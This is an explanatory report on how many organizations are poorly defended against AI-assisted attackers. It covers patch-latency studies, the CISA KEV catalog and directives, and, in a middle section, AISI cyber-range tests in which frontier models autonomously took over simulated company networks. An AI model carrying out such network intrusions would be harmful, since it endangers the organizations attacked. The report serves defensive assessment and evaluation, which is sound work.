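# How well defended real organizations are, and how many would fall to AI-assisted attackers

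## What does it mean for an organization to be well or poorly defended?

A computer network is well defended if taking control of it requires a lot of skill, time or money, and poorly defended if a little of each is enough. Almost every organization, from dental practices to government ministries, now runs a network with some connection to the internet, so criminals and foreign intelligence services can probe it from anywhere. AI has made it more urgent to know how many of these networks are poorly defended. AI companies and the government bodies that test their models describe dangerous hacking ability partly by the kind of target a model can beat, using terms such as "weakly defended", "reasonably hardened" and "hardened". A model that can take over weakly defended networks is a much bigger problem if half of all organizations are weakly defended than if one in a thousand is.

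### From a flaw to a takeover

A manufacturer with 400 staff might let them reach the office network from home through a VPN gateway. The gateway is an edge device, a machine that sits between the internal network and the internet, and an exposed service, one that anyone online can connect to. The gateway's maker then announces a vulnerability, a flaw in the software that an attacker can use, and publishes an update that removes it. The flaw gets a public identifier, its CVE number. The manufacturer's IT staff have to find an evening to install the update, while an attacker works from the same announcement to write an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to gain access. If the exploit is ready before the update is installed, the attacker gets a foothold, meaning control of one machine or account.

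A foothold on a gateway gives an attacker little by itself. The attacker searches for passwords and other credentials, uses them to gain higher privileges, and moves from machine to machine until they capture the account of a domain administrator, who can control every Windows computer in the company. This is a takeover, and it lets the attacker copy the company's files, or encrypt them and demand a ransom. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a consultancy's report on AI attackers, divides the same path into seven stages, from reconnaissance to control of the domain. Many intrusions start with a stolen password or a deceived employee instead of a software flaw, but they proceed in much the same way once the attacker has a foothold.

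Different defenses work at different points on this path. Remediation (updating, reconfiguring or retiring the gateway) removes the vulnerability before the exploit arrives. The KEV catalog, published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists flaws that attackers have already used, so that organizations know which updates are urgent. If no update exists yet, the company can take the service off the open internet or restrict who may connect, so that the exploit cannot reach it. A second login factor makes stolen passwords far less useful. Barriers between parts of the network confine an intruder to the part they entered, and administrators who do their privileged work on a separate machine leave fewer powerful credentials for an intruder to steal. Monitoring can end the intrusion at any point after the foothold, provided someone is there to act on the alert.

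### Practices and resistance

People often confuse two ways of describing the manufacturer's defenses, maturity and hardness. Defensive maturity is how consistently an organization keeps up the practices that protect its systems, such as updating, access control and monitoring. Hardness is the skill, time and money an attacker needs to succeed against it. Mature organizations are usually harder targets, but not always. Suppose the manufacturer installs 99 of every 100 updates within two weeks and trains its staff every year, but has forgotten about a second gateway in a warehouse it bought in 2019. Its maturity is high, but an attacker who finds that gateway can get in easily. A three-person design studio with no security policy has low maturity, but it may be harder to break into if it keeps all its files in a well-run cloud service and has no old gateway.

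Hardness also changes when attackers change, even if the defender does nothing. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen AI-assisted attacks climb since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap AI models, and noted that none of the weaknesses involved was new. This is an example of modest automated uplift, in which AI makes known attack methods faster, cheaper and easier to repeat but doesn't invent new ones. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had made the same point three weeks earlier, warning that attackers can now find and use old vulnerabilities, "tolerated for far too long", at scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber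 chief*). An organization that kept the same habits through 2026 was probably easier to attack at the end of the year than at the start.

Most existing grading assesses maturity. The US standards agency's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2024) uses four Tiers to describe how rigorously an organization governs and manages cyber risk: Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. At Tier 2, for instance, people across the organization are aware of the risks but have no organization-wide approach to them, and they share security information informally. According to a companion guide (NIST, 2024), an organization's leadership generally selects the Tier it should meet, and the organization may customize the Tier descriptions or write new ones. Two companies at Tier 3 may therefore have assessed themselves against different descriptions.

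The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit, uses a checklist instead. Its *18 is the new 20* lists 153 safeguards in three cumulative implementation groups: 56 in the first, another 74 in the second and the last 23 in the third. CIS calls the first group "essential cyber hygiene" and intends it to protect against the most common attacks. But an enterprise's group depends on its risk profile and resources, and the second group is for organizations with more money and expertise and also greater exposure to risk. A hospital in the second group should have the safeguards in the first two groups, but it may not have them, and attackers may well be trying harder to get in.

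The UK's Cyber Essentials, run by the NCSC, certifies that an organization has basic protection against common online threats. For the ordinary certificate, an applicant answers a questionnaire about its own controls. The "Plus" version adds a technical check by an outsider. That check is more closely tied to the organization's actual systems than a Tier chosen by its leaders, but it still only tests whether particular controls are in place.

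A measurement of hardness would have to record how long a competent attacker needed to get in, and none of these schemes does. The grades are still useful evidence, but low grades are stronger evidence than high ones. An organization without the 56 basic safeguards is open to exactly the attacks that automation makes easier, while one with all 153 could still have a forgotten gateway at a warehouse.

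### Averages, and what to count

Suppose somebody did measure hardness, in days of work by a competent attacker, for two towns with ten organizations each. In the first town, every organization would take ten days to breach. In the second, five would take two days and five would take eighteen, so the average is also ten. A criminal willing to work nine days on any one victim could breach none of the organizations in the first town and five in the second. If an AI tool then cut the work by a fifth, each organization in the first town would take eight days, and the criminal could breach all ten. In the second town, the times would drop to 1.6 and 14.4 days, so the criminal could still breach only the same five.

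The average level of defense is close to useless for predicting how many more organizations would fall if attackers improved modestly. That depends on how many organizations are defended just well enough to stop today's attackers, and finding that number requires knowing the whole distribution of defense levels.

The choice of unit also matters, because the same facts look very different when counted by organization, by machine or by individual unpatched flaw. In a hypothetical group of 100 organizations, five are large, with 10,000 machines each, and 95 are small, with 20 machines each, so the five large ones own 96% of the machines. Over a year, 20 vulnerabilities are found that affect every machine, each fixed by its own update. Each large organization misses one update on 200 of its machines. Of the small ones, 57 install every update, and 38 miss ten updates on every machine.

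| Unit counted | Total | Still unpatched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations with at least one gap | 100 | 43 | 43% |
| Machines with at least one gap | 51,900 | 1,760 | 3.4% |
| Individual flaws, counted once per machine | 1,038,000 | 8,600 | 0.8% |

A software company that reports 99% of flaws fixed and a researcher who reports gaps at 43% of organizations could both be correctly describing these 100 organizations. Counting organizations is the right way to estimate how many would fall, because one foothold may be enough. But the count groups together organizations with very different weaknesses. The 43 include all five large organizations, whose few missed updates may be deep inside the network where no outsider can reach them, and 38 small ones that are missing half the year's updates everywhere. In a study that samples machines, those 38 would barely appear, because 96 of every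 100 machines sampled belong to the five large organizations.

### How AI developers describe the targets

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, sets two thresholds for cyber capability. A model reaches "High" if it can automate complete operations "against reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. It reaches "Critical" if it can develop working zero-day exploits, which target flaws unknown to the software's maker, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal".

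OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the Critical threshold as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems". On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a High rating. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, the first model to receive that rating. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released in November and has the same rating.

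In the evidence for that decision, "hardened" described software. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system. These results are serious because nearly every organization runs a browser. But they don't establish how Astra would fare against a company with a hardened browser, a neglected gateway and somebody watching the alerts, even though the word "hardened" is used for both software and companies.

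*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security firm Irregular, uses "hardened" differently again. Irregular gave the model 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" class. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". The firm had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but its predictions were not very accurate. Astra solved 30% of the Medium challenges and 39% of the Hard ones, while Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. If specialists cannot reliably rank single pieces of software by how hard they are to break, there is some reason to doubt a phrase that ranks whole organizations.

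### Tests on simulated networks

The closest thing to a direct measurement of hardness comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and lets models attack them without human help. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, gave results for a range called The Last Ones. Taking over this network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

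A long chain of steps magnifies small differences in skill. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent (they are not, so this is only a rough guide), a model that finished 3 times in 10 would succeed at each step about 96% of the time. Raising that to a little over 98% would double how often it finished. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview finished 6 times in 10 in a later round of tests. It also got through a simulated industrial control system where every earlier model had failed.

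In the test behind AISI's April result, the range had no active defenders and little of the defensive software that real companies often run, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when it already had access to the network, and could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

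AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, tested AI models on Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building the range with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. They did not plant a route in for attackers. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the protections, including three separate administrative zones, a dedicated workstation for privileged work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research zone in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

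Sol's failure is informative because Sol had nearly completed the older range, The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Hardening the network thus made the difference between near-success and failure for Sol, which was released in July, but it did not stop the two Astra models tested by the end of the autumn. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) repeats the institute's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time or better prompting. The median successful run on Zero Energy took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429 of computing, and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168, a drop in cost of about 60%.

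Those prices come from conditions that favored the attacker. The institute tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. A configuration mistake let them reach protected internal services from the start, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, but without login credentials. One built-in Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software was missing the most recent updates. The most important gap was the lack of a security team to notice an intruder and respond. Thesis9 notes that the range had only automated controls, so the institute cannot tell from it whether a model would escape detection on a live network. Zero Energy was therefore hardened but only partly defended, and the institute has not yet reported a result against human defenders.

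Zero Energy is also an unusual company, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that piles up in most offices. Zorz quotes the institute as saying that a network without cloud services "is unusual today". Having none of these probably makes Zero Energy harder to break into than many real networks of its size, but it also has no security team, which makes it easier to break into than the best of them. The institute regards the results as a lower bound on what these models can do. In response, the NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

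Neither OpenAI nor the institute has estimated how many organizations resemble The Last Ones and how many resemble Zero Energy. OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical refer to reasonably hardened targets without listing or counting them. The institute designed its "small, weakly defended" network but hasn't estimated how many real companies match it. Tests on real networks, where professionals break in with the owner's permission, give some idea of what happens after an attacker gains a foothold. There is much more evidence about the first line of defense. The institute's advice after the April test began with applying security updates regularly, and researchers have measured for years how long organizations take to do this.

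## How long do organizations take to install security updates?

In the studies below, the time it takes for half of the systems with a newly announced flaw to get the update usually ranges from about two days to nearly nine months. The last tenth often take more than a year, and some never get the update. These slow systems matter most for estimating how many organizations would fall to a better attacker, but they are the hardest to measure.

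### Starting and stopping the clock

Patch latency is the time between when an organization could have installed an update and when it did. Researchers can measure it from when the software's maker releases the patch, when a public advisory describes the flaw, or when the organization's own scanner finds the flaw. The same company can look slow or quick depending on which starting point they choose.

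Advisories for open-source software now follow the patch much sooner than they used to. In *X.js* (2026), a benchmark built from flaws in packages for Node.js (a system for running JavaScript on servers), the median gap was 64 days for advisories from 2021 and has been one to five days since 2023. This change can make organizations appear to update faster when the time is counted from the patch's release. A company that always updates 30 days after the advisory would have taken about 94 days in 2021 and would take 31 to 35 now, an apparent drop of about two thirds.

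Some open-source projects patch a flaw long before it is publicly disclosed. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 flaws that became public at least a year after their first trace in a project's files. The median flaw had a patch after 9 days but no public disclosure until day 619. Users of such a package had a fix available for well over a year without a public warning that they needed it. These cases aren't typical, since they come from the slowest 15% of about 21,000 flaws.

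The measured time to install an update ends when somebody observes the fix. Researchers can repeatedly scan an exposed service from the internet until it no longer behaves like the vulnerable version. This works on anyone's exposed services but misses the inside of a network. Researchers can also collect reports from software agents on the machines themselves. Agents can find programs that nobody has opened for years, but only on machines whose owners chose that product. The way installation is measured can greatly change the result. One early study of the Chrome browser counted copies in active use and concluded that 97% moved to a new version within 21 days. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) used agents and found that Chrome needed 246 days to reach 90%, because its data included unused copies on hard drives.

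### Systems that drop out of view

When a study ends, some systems are still unpatched and others have disappeared from view. Their owners may have patched them, scrapped them or moved them behind a firewall. Researchers account for these systems with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early. In patching studies, it measures the time until a system is updated rather than the time until a patient dies.

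The survival curve, S(t), is the share of affected systems still unpatched t days after the clock starts. It begins at 1 and can only fall or stay level. The half-life is the day on which it reaches 0.5. Researchers usually estimate the curve with the Kaplan-Meier formula, which multiplies one factor for each day on which somebody installed the patch:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … up to day t

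Here d is the number of systems that got the patch on that day, and n is the number that were unpatched and still under observation just before. Suppose researchers follow 100 vulnerable firewalls. On day 10, owners patch 40 of them. On day 20, another 20 stop responding. On day 30, owners patch 10 of the 40 still under observation. The estimated share still unpatched is (1 − 40/100) × (1 − 10/40) = 0.45, or 45%. It would be 30% if the researchers counted the 20 missing firewalls as patched, 50% if they counted them as unpatched, and 37.5% if they left them out.

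The formula assumes that systems that dropped out of the data would have been patched at the same rate as those that remained. That is reasonable for a PC whose owner cancels an antivirus subscription, but doubtful for a firewall whose owner unplugged it because of the flaw.

The simplest model of the curve is the exponential S(t) = exp(−bt), where b is the rate at which unpatched systems get the patch and does not change over time. The half-life is ln 2 / b, or about 0.69 / b. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) uses b = 1/144 per day in its models of how AI might affect attack and defense, based on an older finding that, for about half of all vulnerabilities, half of the systems had the patch within about 100 days. With that value, 81% of systems are unpatched after a month and 29% after six months. Lohn and Jackson cared more about how the quantities interact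 than about exact values. They also noted that some systems may never be able to take a patch, which a pure exponential cannot represent.

### Debian, Heartbleed and 8.4 million PCs

A flaw disclosed in May 2008 had caused the version of the OpenSSL encryption library in Debian, a popular edition of Linux, to produce guessable keys since 2006. Administrators had to install an update, generate new keys and usually obtain new certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, scanned more than 50,000 web servers about once a day for almost six months, starting four days after the disclosure. They found weak keys on 751 servers. Owners fixed 507 of these during the survey, 206 were still vulnerable on the last day and 38 had stopped responding.

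The researchers counted 30% of the servers that were vulnerable at the start as still vulnerable at the end. When they grouped servers with the same certificate, which is closer to counting owners, the figure was 49%.

Earlier surveys of serious server flaws had found a burst of patching, with a half-life of 10 to 20 days. In one of them, almost nobody patched after the first month. But owners fixed the Debian flaw slowly throughout the six months, probably in part because certificates expire. About 34% of all the servers in the survey changed their certificates in that time, and most of those had no weak key to replace. Some owners probably fixed the flaw by accident when they renewed their certificates.

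Heartbleed, disclosed on April 7, 2014, was another flaw in OpenSSL. It let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and keys. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) estimated that 24% to 55% of encrypted sites among the world's million most popular were vulnerable at first. The share was down to 11.5% by the first scan, on April 9, so owners fixed more than half of the vulnerable sites within two days. By June 4 it was 3.1%, which means that about 27% of the sites still vulnerable on April 9 remained so eight weeks later. Nearly all the improvement came in the first two weeks.

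These figures are slightly too low, because the scanner recorded a server as safe whenever a test timed out. The researchers estimated that it missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers. Some of the fixes were also incomplete. Of the sites still vulnerable on April 9, 73% installed the patch within a month, but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of the sites that replaced them, 14% kept the old private key, which an attacker might already have copied.

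The most popular sites were much faster than the rest. All of the top 500 were safe within 48 hours, and the most popular site that was still vulnerable ranked 689th. Across the wider internet, ten networks, nearly all of them run by hosting or cloud companies, contained more than half of the vulnerable servers. In late April the vulnerable share of all encrypted servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in one day, mostly because a handful of those companies updated their machines in bulk. The number of vulnerable organizations would hardly have changed that day, because so few companies were responsible for the drop.

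Nappa and colleagues studied desktop programs, which an internet scan cannot reach. They used reports from Symantec's consumer antivirus software on 8.4 million Windows PCs between 2008 and 2012, covering 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten programs. For the median vulnerability, it took 45 days to patch half of the vulnerable PCs, compared with 18 days for PCs belonging to security analysts.

The differences between programs were even larger. Patches for Chrome, which updated itself from its first version, took 15 days to reach half of the PCs. Patches for Microsoft Word took 79 days, and those for Apple's QuickTime player took 268. No patch for Wireshark, a network analysis tool that could only be updated manually, reached half of the PCs during the study. The PCs ran consumer antivirus software, so the results are only indirect evidence about organizations. The researchers also noted that company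 administrators commonly turn off automatic updates.

### Why the median is misleading

An exponential curve has only one parameter, so anyone who knows its half-life can work out the rest. Real populations are mixtures. Suppose a new flaw affects a large number of VPN gateways, of which 70% have diligent owners and a half-life of 10 days, while the other 30% have a half-life of 300 days. The survival curve is then

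S(t) = 0.7 × 2^(−t/10) + 0.3 × 2^(−t/300)

Fitting a single exponential only to the share unpatched on day 30 gives b ≈ 0.033 per day. The table compares that fit's forecast with the actual mixture.

| Day | Actually unpatched | Slow owners' share of the unpatched | Forecast from one exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 10 | 64% | 46% | 72% |
| 30 | 37% | 76% | 37% |
| 90 | 25% | 99% | 5% |
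| 180 | 20% | 100% | 0.2% |
| 365 | 13% | 100% | less than 0.001% |

By day 180, about 80 times as many gateways are still unpatched as the forecast predicted. The quick owners have all patched by then, and about 0.2% of the remaining owners patch each day.

The half-life of the whole mixture is about 17 days. If the diligent owners patched twice as fast, it would drop to 9 days, but the share unpatched at day 180 would still be 20%. A security vendor could then truthfully report that the median patching time had halved in a year, even though an attacker looking for old flaws would have as many targets as before.

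The slowest desktop PCs took much longer to update than an exponential curve would predict. Chrome updates reached half of the PCs in 15 days and 90% in 246 days, but on an exponential curve with the same halfway point they would have reached 90% in 50 days. Word updates took 799 days to reach 90%, compared with 262 days on an exponential curve, and only half of them reached 90% before the study ended.

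It also matters whether the same owners are slow every time. Suppose ten flaws like this one appear, each leaving 20% of gateways unpatched after 180 days. If that 20% always comes from the same 30% of owners, about 30% of gateways will take more than 180 days to install at least one of the ten updates. If owners are slow at random, about 89% will. Measurements of one flaw at a time cannot distinguish these cases, but the differences between popular and obscure websites, and between security analysts and everyone else, suggest that slowness is at least partly a lasting trait.

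### Has patching become faster?

Updates probably are installed faster now for desktop programs that update themselves. Firefox, Adobe Reader and Adobe's Flash Player gained silent updates only in 2011 or 2012, near the end of the period that Nappa and colleagues studied, so the long delays they recorded come mostly from versions that needed the user's help to update. Lohn and Jackson also thought that deployment times had shortened somewhat over recent decades. We can't infer much from either point about gateways and servers, where an administrator often still has to schedule the restart.

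Newer research has mostly measured how long developers take to write patches. According to *X.js*, the share of Node.js advisories with no recorded patch fell from 44% in 2021 to 6% in 2026. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) found that open-source projects took a median of 34 days to deal with a vulnerability in their own code, and that there was a 20% chance the work was unfinished after 150 days. The study's data end in 2022 and exclude fixes made more than a year after a flaw was published, so the slowest fixes took longer than these figures suggest.

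A company can take just as long to install a patch that was released promptly as one that was released late. None of these studies measured installation times at organizations in 2025 or 2026, so the older half-lives are weak evidence of how fast organizations patch now, and the slow tail may have shrunk. It is safer to infer that a long tail still exists, because it appeared in both web servers and desktop programs, in flaws with different remedies, and in data from both scans and monitoring agents.

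### Why updates are late

*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) studied an Australian state health agency and the American company that updated the operating systems on the agency's 1,500 servers. The researchers analyzed task lists from the two organizations' patch meetings between October 2016 and May 2021, and sat in on 66 of the meetings. The agency's timetable allowed four weeks from a patch's release to its installation. Of 232 closed tasks, 132 ran late and 57 were on time. The researchers excluded the other 43 for reasons such as being duplicates or having no end date.

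That is a 70% failure rate among the tasks they could judge. The rate for ordinary patches may be lower, because staff presumably logged the patches that needed discussion. But the researchers left out the 36 tasks that were still open, which may have included some of the slowest.

Late tasks had about three causes on average. Poor coordination was the most common, at 25% of all causes, followed by waiting for someone else's information or patch, at 17%. More than half of the delays happened during deployment, when staff install the patch and restart the server. The servers supported hospitals, and their usual four-hour maintenance window was too short for patches that needed several restarts. In one case, staff asked the business side to approve moving a server's window because its nightly backup was slowing the patching, and five weeks later they had no reply. In late 2019 a ban on changes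 pushed November's patches for the medical records servers into December, and the team canceled December's round.

Testing was also slow, with delays averaging 3.6 months. A patch can break software that depends on the patched program, and some of the agency's systems had no separate test environment, so staff found faults on live machines. Delays in the earlier stage of scanning for flaws and deciding which to fix first also averaged 3.6 months.

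The teams had no shared online record of their servers, and they waited for each other to supply details such as which versions were running. This study included delays only for servers the teams knew about, because nobody would have added a forgotten gateway to the task list.

Old products caused some of the longest delays. Many of the agency's legacy systems ran critical medical services, and it could upgrade them, retire them or pay the maker for extended support, but every option was expensive. Replacing an outdated browser on one group of old servers should have taken a week but took almost 11 months. Unsupported software is common elsewhere too. Markatos and Smaragdakis examined 44.3 million internet-facing hosts and found that more than 6 million, about 14%, ran at least one end-of-life version of popular software. Unless the owner has bought extended support, that software will get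 no updates for new flaws, and the survival curve stays flat until somebody replaces it.

A large agency with an outside contractor has to coordinate more than most organizations do, so the causes of delay may rank differently at a small firm. But nearly all organizations need to restart machines that people are using.

### Delay, neglect and accepted risk

An outside scan can show that a server is unpatched but not why. At the health agency, most of the late tasks were delays, where somebody knew about the flaw and was working through approvals, tests and restarts. With neglect, nobody is working on a fix, because nobody knows that the system exists, that it has a flaw or whose job it is to patch it. In other cases an organization knows about the flaw and decides to leave it unpatched, perhaps because the update would stop a machine that a hospital ward depends on. The agency's teams discussed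 such exemptions at their meetings and planned stopgap measures for systems whose patches would be late.

Three weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, Durumeric and colleagues began notifying the operators of servers that were still vulnerable. They sent the notices in two waves so that they could compare operators who had been notified with those who had not yet been. Patching was 47% higher among the notified operators. Even with a flaw as famous as Heartbleed, many of the slow operators had apparently not known their servers were vulnerable, or had needed a push.

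An unpatched system may be in less danger if the organization has knowingly accepted the risk, because it can restrict who may connect to the system and watch it closely. A neglected system is unlikely to get either protection. But accepting a risk involves guessing how likely attackers are to use the flaw, and a guess that was sensible in 2023 may be wrong once AI has made old flaws easier to exploit. Organizations don't need to make this guess for flaws in the KEV catalog, because attackers have already used them.

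## What does the US catalog of exploited flaws reveal about patching?

Organizations fix the flaws in the KEV catalog sooner than other flaws, but many still take weeks or months, and some never finish. Published median fix times range from 9 to 174 days, mostly because the studies count different things. Those differences have to be accounted for before the figures can be used to estimate how many organizations are easy targets.

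### How a flaw gets onto the list

Software makers and researchers publish tens of thousands of new vulnerabilities a year, and CISA created the catalog in November 2021 to tell federal agencies which ones to fix first. Under *BOD 22-01*, the CISA order that set it up, a flaw can be listed only if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence that somebody has used it in a real attack, and a clear remedy, such as an update from the maker. Failed attacks count as evidence, but scanning for the flaw or publishing a demonstration of it does not, according to *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), a study for the security ratings company Bitsight.

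CISA gets most of its evidence from security companies, researchers and other governments. Its analysts also search public reports every day. If they aren't fully confident in a report, they make a note of it and leave the flaw out of the catalog. Reliable evidence of an old attack is enough for a listing, so a listed flaw may not be under attack now.

By February 2026 the catalog had more than 1,500 entries, and attackers had used 65% of them in the previous year. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* takes these figures from Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, an annual study of security incidents. The catalog contains only a small share of public flaws. When CISA set it up, the agency estimated that attackers had ever used fewer than 4% of all public flaws.

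The catalog omits several kinds of exploited flaws. CISA cannot list a flaw until a remedy exists, even if attackers are already using it. It also misses attacks that nobody reports to it or that it cannot confirm. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future counted 161 exploited flaws in the first half of 2025, more than the catalog listed in that period (Security Point Break, 2026). Edwards suspects that CISA also leaves out software that federal agencies are unlikely to run.

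The catalog's largest omission is everything without a CVE number, including weak passwords and most configuration mistakes. In the more than 22,000 breaches that Verizon analyzed for 2026, exploited flaws accounted for 31% of the known ways in, up from 20% a year earlier. An organization that fixed every listed flaw the day it was listed could still be breached through a stolen password.

The catalog also depends on which flaws attackers have found worth their time. If AI makes exploits easy to write, some of the other 96% may become worth using, and having patched every flaw in the catalog will be less reassuring than it was in 2021.

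### Two sets of deadlines

Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 22-01, a compulsory order issued to civilian federal agencies in 2021, gave them two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA could change these limits, and Edwards found that from the spring of 2022 it mostly gave three weeks. An agency that couldn't update a system in time had to isolate it or take it off the network, and CISA granted no waivers. Agencies also had to report their progress, but there was no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

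CISA issued a replacement, BOD 26-04, on June 10, 2026. It revokes both the 2021 directive and an older one on internet-facing systems, as ExecutiveGov reported. In CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the urgency of an update depends on four questions:

- Can the public internet reach the vulnerable system?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Does the exploit give the attacker total control of the system, or only partial control?

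Each question has two possible answers, which makes 16 combinations. A table in the directive sets how soon the update is due for each combination and lets lower-risk updates wait. CISA gave AI as one reason for the change, because attackers who use it may need less time to turn a patch into an exploit. The last two questions apply to flaws that nobody has attacked yet, so deadlines no longer depend only on past attacks.

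For every CVE number, CISA publishes its answers to three of the questions. An agency has to answer the first itself, which it can only do for systems it knows about. In its announcement of the directive, CISA (2026) therefore told agencies to tag every publicly exposed system and to confirm their internet addresses and domain names each quarter. Tenable, which sells scanning software, expects these rules to be difficult for organizations that scan only periodically and rank flaws by severity score. In some cases agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before the update, because updating a gateway closes the flaw but doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it.

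The best public evidence on whether federal agencies comply is two years older than the new directive. Edwards found that agencies were 63% more likely than other organizations to fix a listed flaw by CISA's deadline, with an average gap of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies were on time in 53.6% of cases and other organizations in 34.2%. Across all organizations, few of which were required to comply, 40% of fixes were on time.

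Both groups' results probably look worse than they should, because Bitsight's data can miss owners who fixed a flaw early. Bitsight could detect one flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail server only from September 2023, and none of the owners it then found had met the deadline. For Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL that is also in the catalog, owners met the deadline in 0.44% of the cases in Bitsight's data, but that figure leaves out everyone who fixed it in 2014. Since this problem affects agencies and other organizations alike, the gap between them is more trustworthy than either group's result.

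### What Bitsight could see from outside

Bitsight scans the whole internet, so its study covered organizations whether or not they were customers. Edwards looked at 1.4 million of them in 2023, excluding cloud and other service providers. The scanner could detect 195 of the flaws in the catalog, about a fifth.

At some point during the year, 35.3% of the organizations had at least one of these flaws on an internet-facing system. Of those, about two thirds had more than one, a quarter had more than five, and roughly a tenth had ten or more. The true share with any listed flaw must have been higher, because the scanner could not detect the other four fifths of the catalog or scan inside a network.

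The one-third figure covers a whole year, so it includes organizations that were exposed for only a few days. Edwards also calculated each organization's average number of listed flaws per week. The average was above one for 60% of the affected organizations, or about 21% of all organizations in the study. Few organizations had many different flaws, so most of these probably left the same flaws open for months. A fifth is therefore a better estimate than a third for the share of organizations that were persistently exposed.

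Not all of those organizations were easy to break into. Bitsight identifies flaws without trying to exploit them, and Edwards notes that some owners may have had other protections.

The median time to fix a listed flaw was 174 days from Bitsight's first detection, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Among the listed flaws, how often owners met the deadline varied widely by product. BlueKeep, a 2019 flaw in Windows, affected more than 1% of organizations, and owners fixed it by the deadline more than 60% of the time. A 2022 flaw in the Exchange mail server affected about 6% of organizations, and owners fixed it by the deadline about 9% of the time. An organization that patches one product promptly may be very slow with another, perhaps because a mail server is harder to take offline.

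Sectors differed both in how often they had listed flaws and in how quickly they fixed them:

| | Quick to fix | Slow to fix |
|---|---|---|
| **Often exposed** | Technology | Education, government, nonprofits |
| **Less often exposed** | Insurance, credit unions, engineering | |

Technology companies had the third-highest exposure of any industry, probably because they run many public systems, but they were among the quickest to fix the flaws. Schools and universities were exposed and slow to patch. They also had an unusually large number of systems with a 2012 flaw in the web programming language PHP, which Edwards took as a sign of neglected equipment. The government category combines federal agencies with state and local bodies. The federal agencies did comparatively well, so the category's slowness presumably came from the state and local bodies.

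Countries showed the same split between exposure and patching speed. Germany had above-average exposure but fixed flaws fastest in Europe, while the UK had relatively low exposure but fixed them slowly. A ranking based only on how many organizations have a listed flaw would put Germany behind the UK, even though German organizations fix those flaws sooner.

Moody's Ratings (2026), a credit rating agency, also found education slow to patch, along with telecommunications. Sectors where more organizations had left a listed flaw open for more than 45 days went on to have more cyber incidents. This is only weak support for using open KEV flaws as a sign of poor defenses, because the comparison is between whole sectors and criminals may have other reasons to prefer the sectors with the most old flaws.

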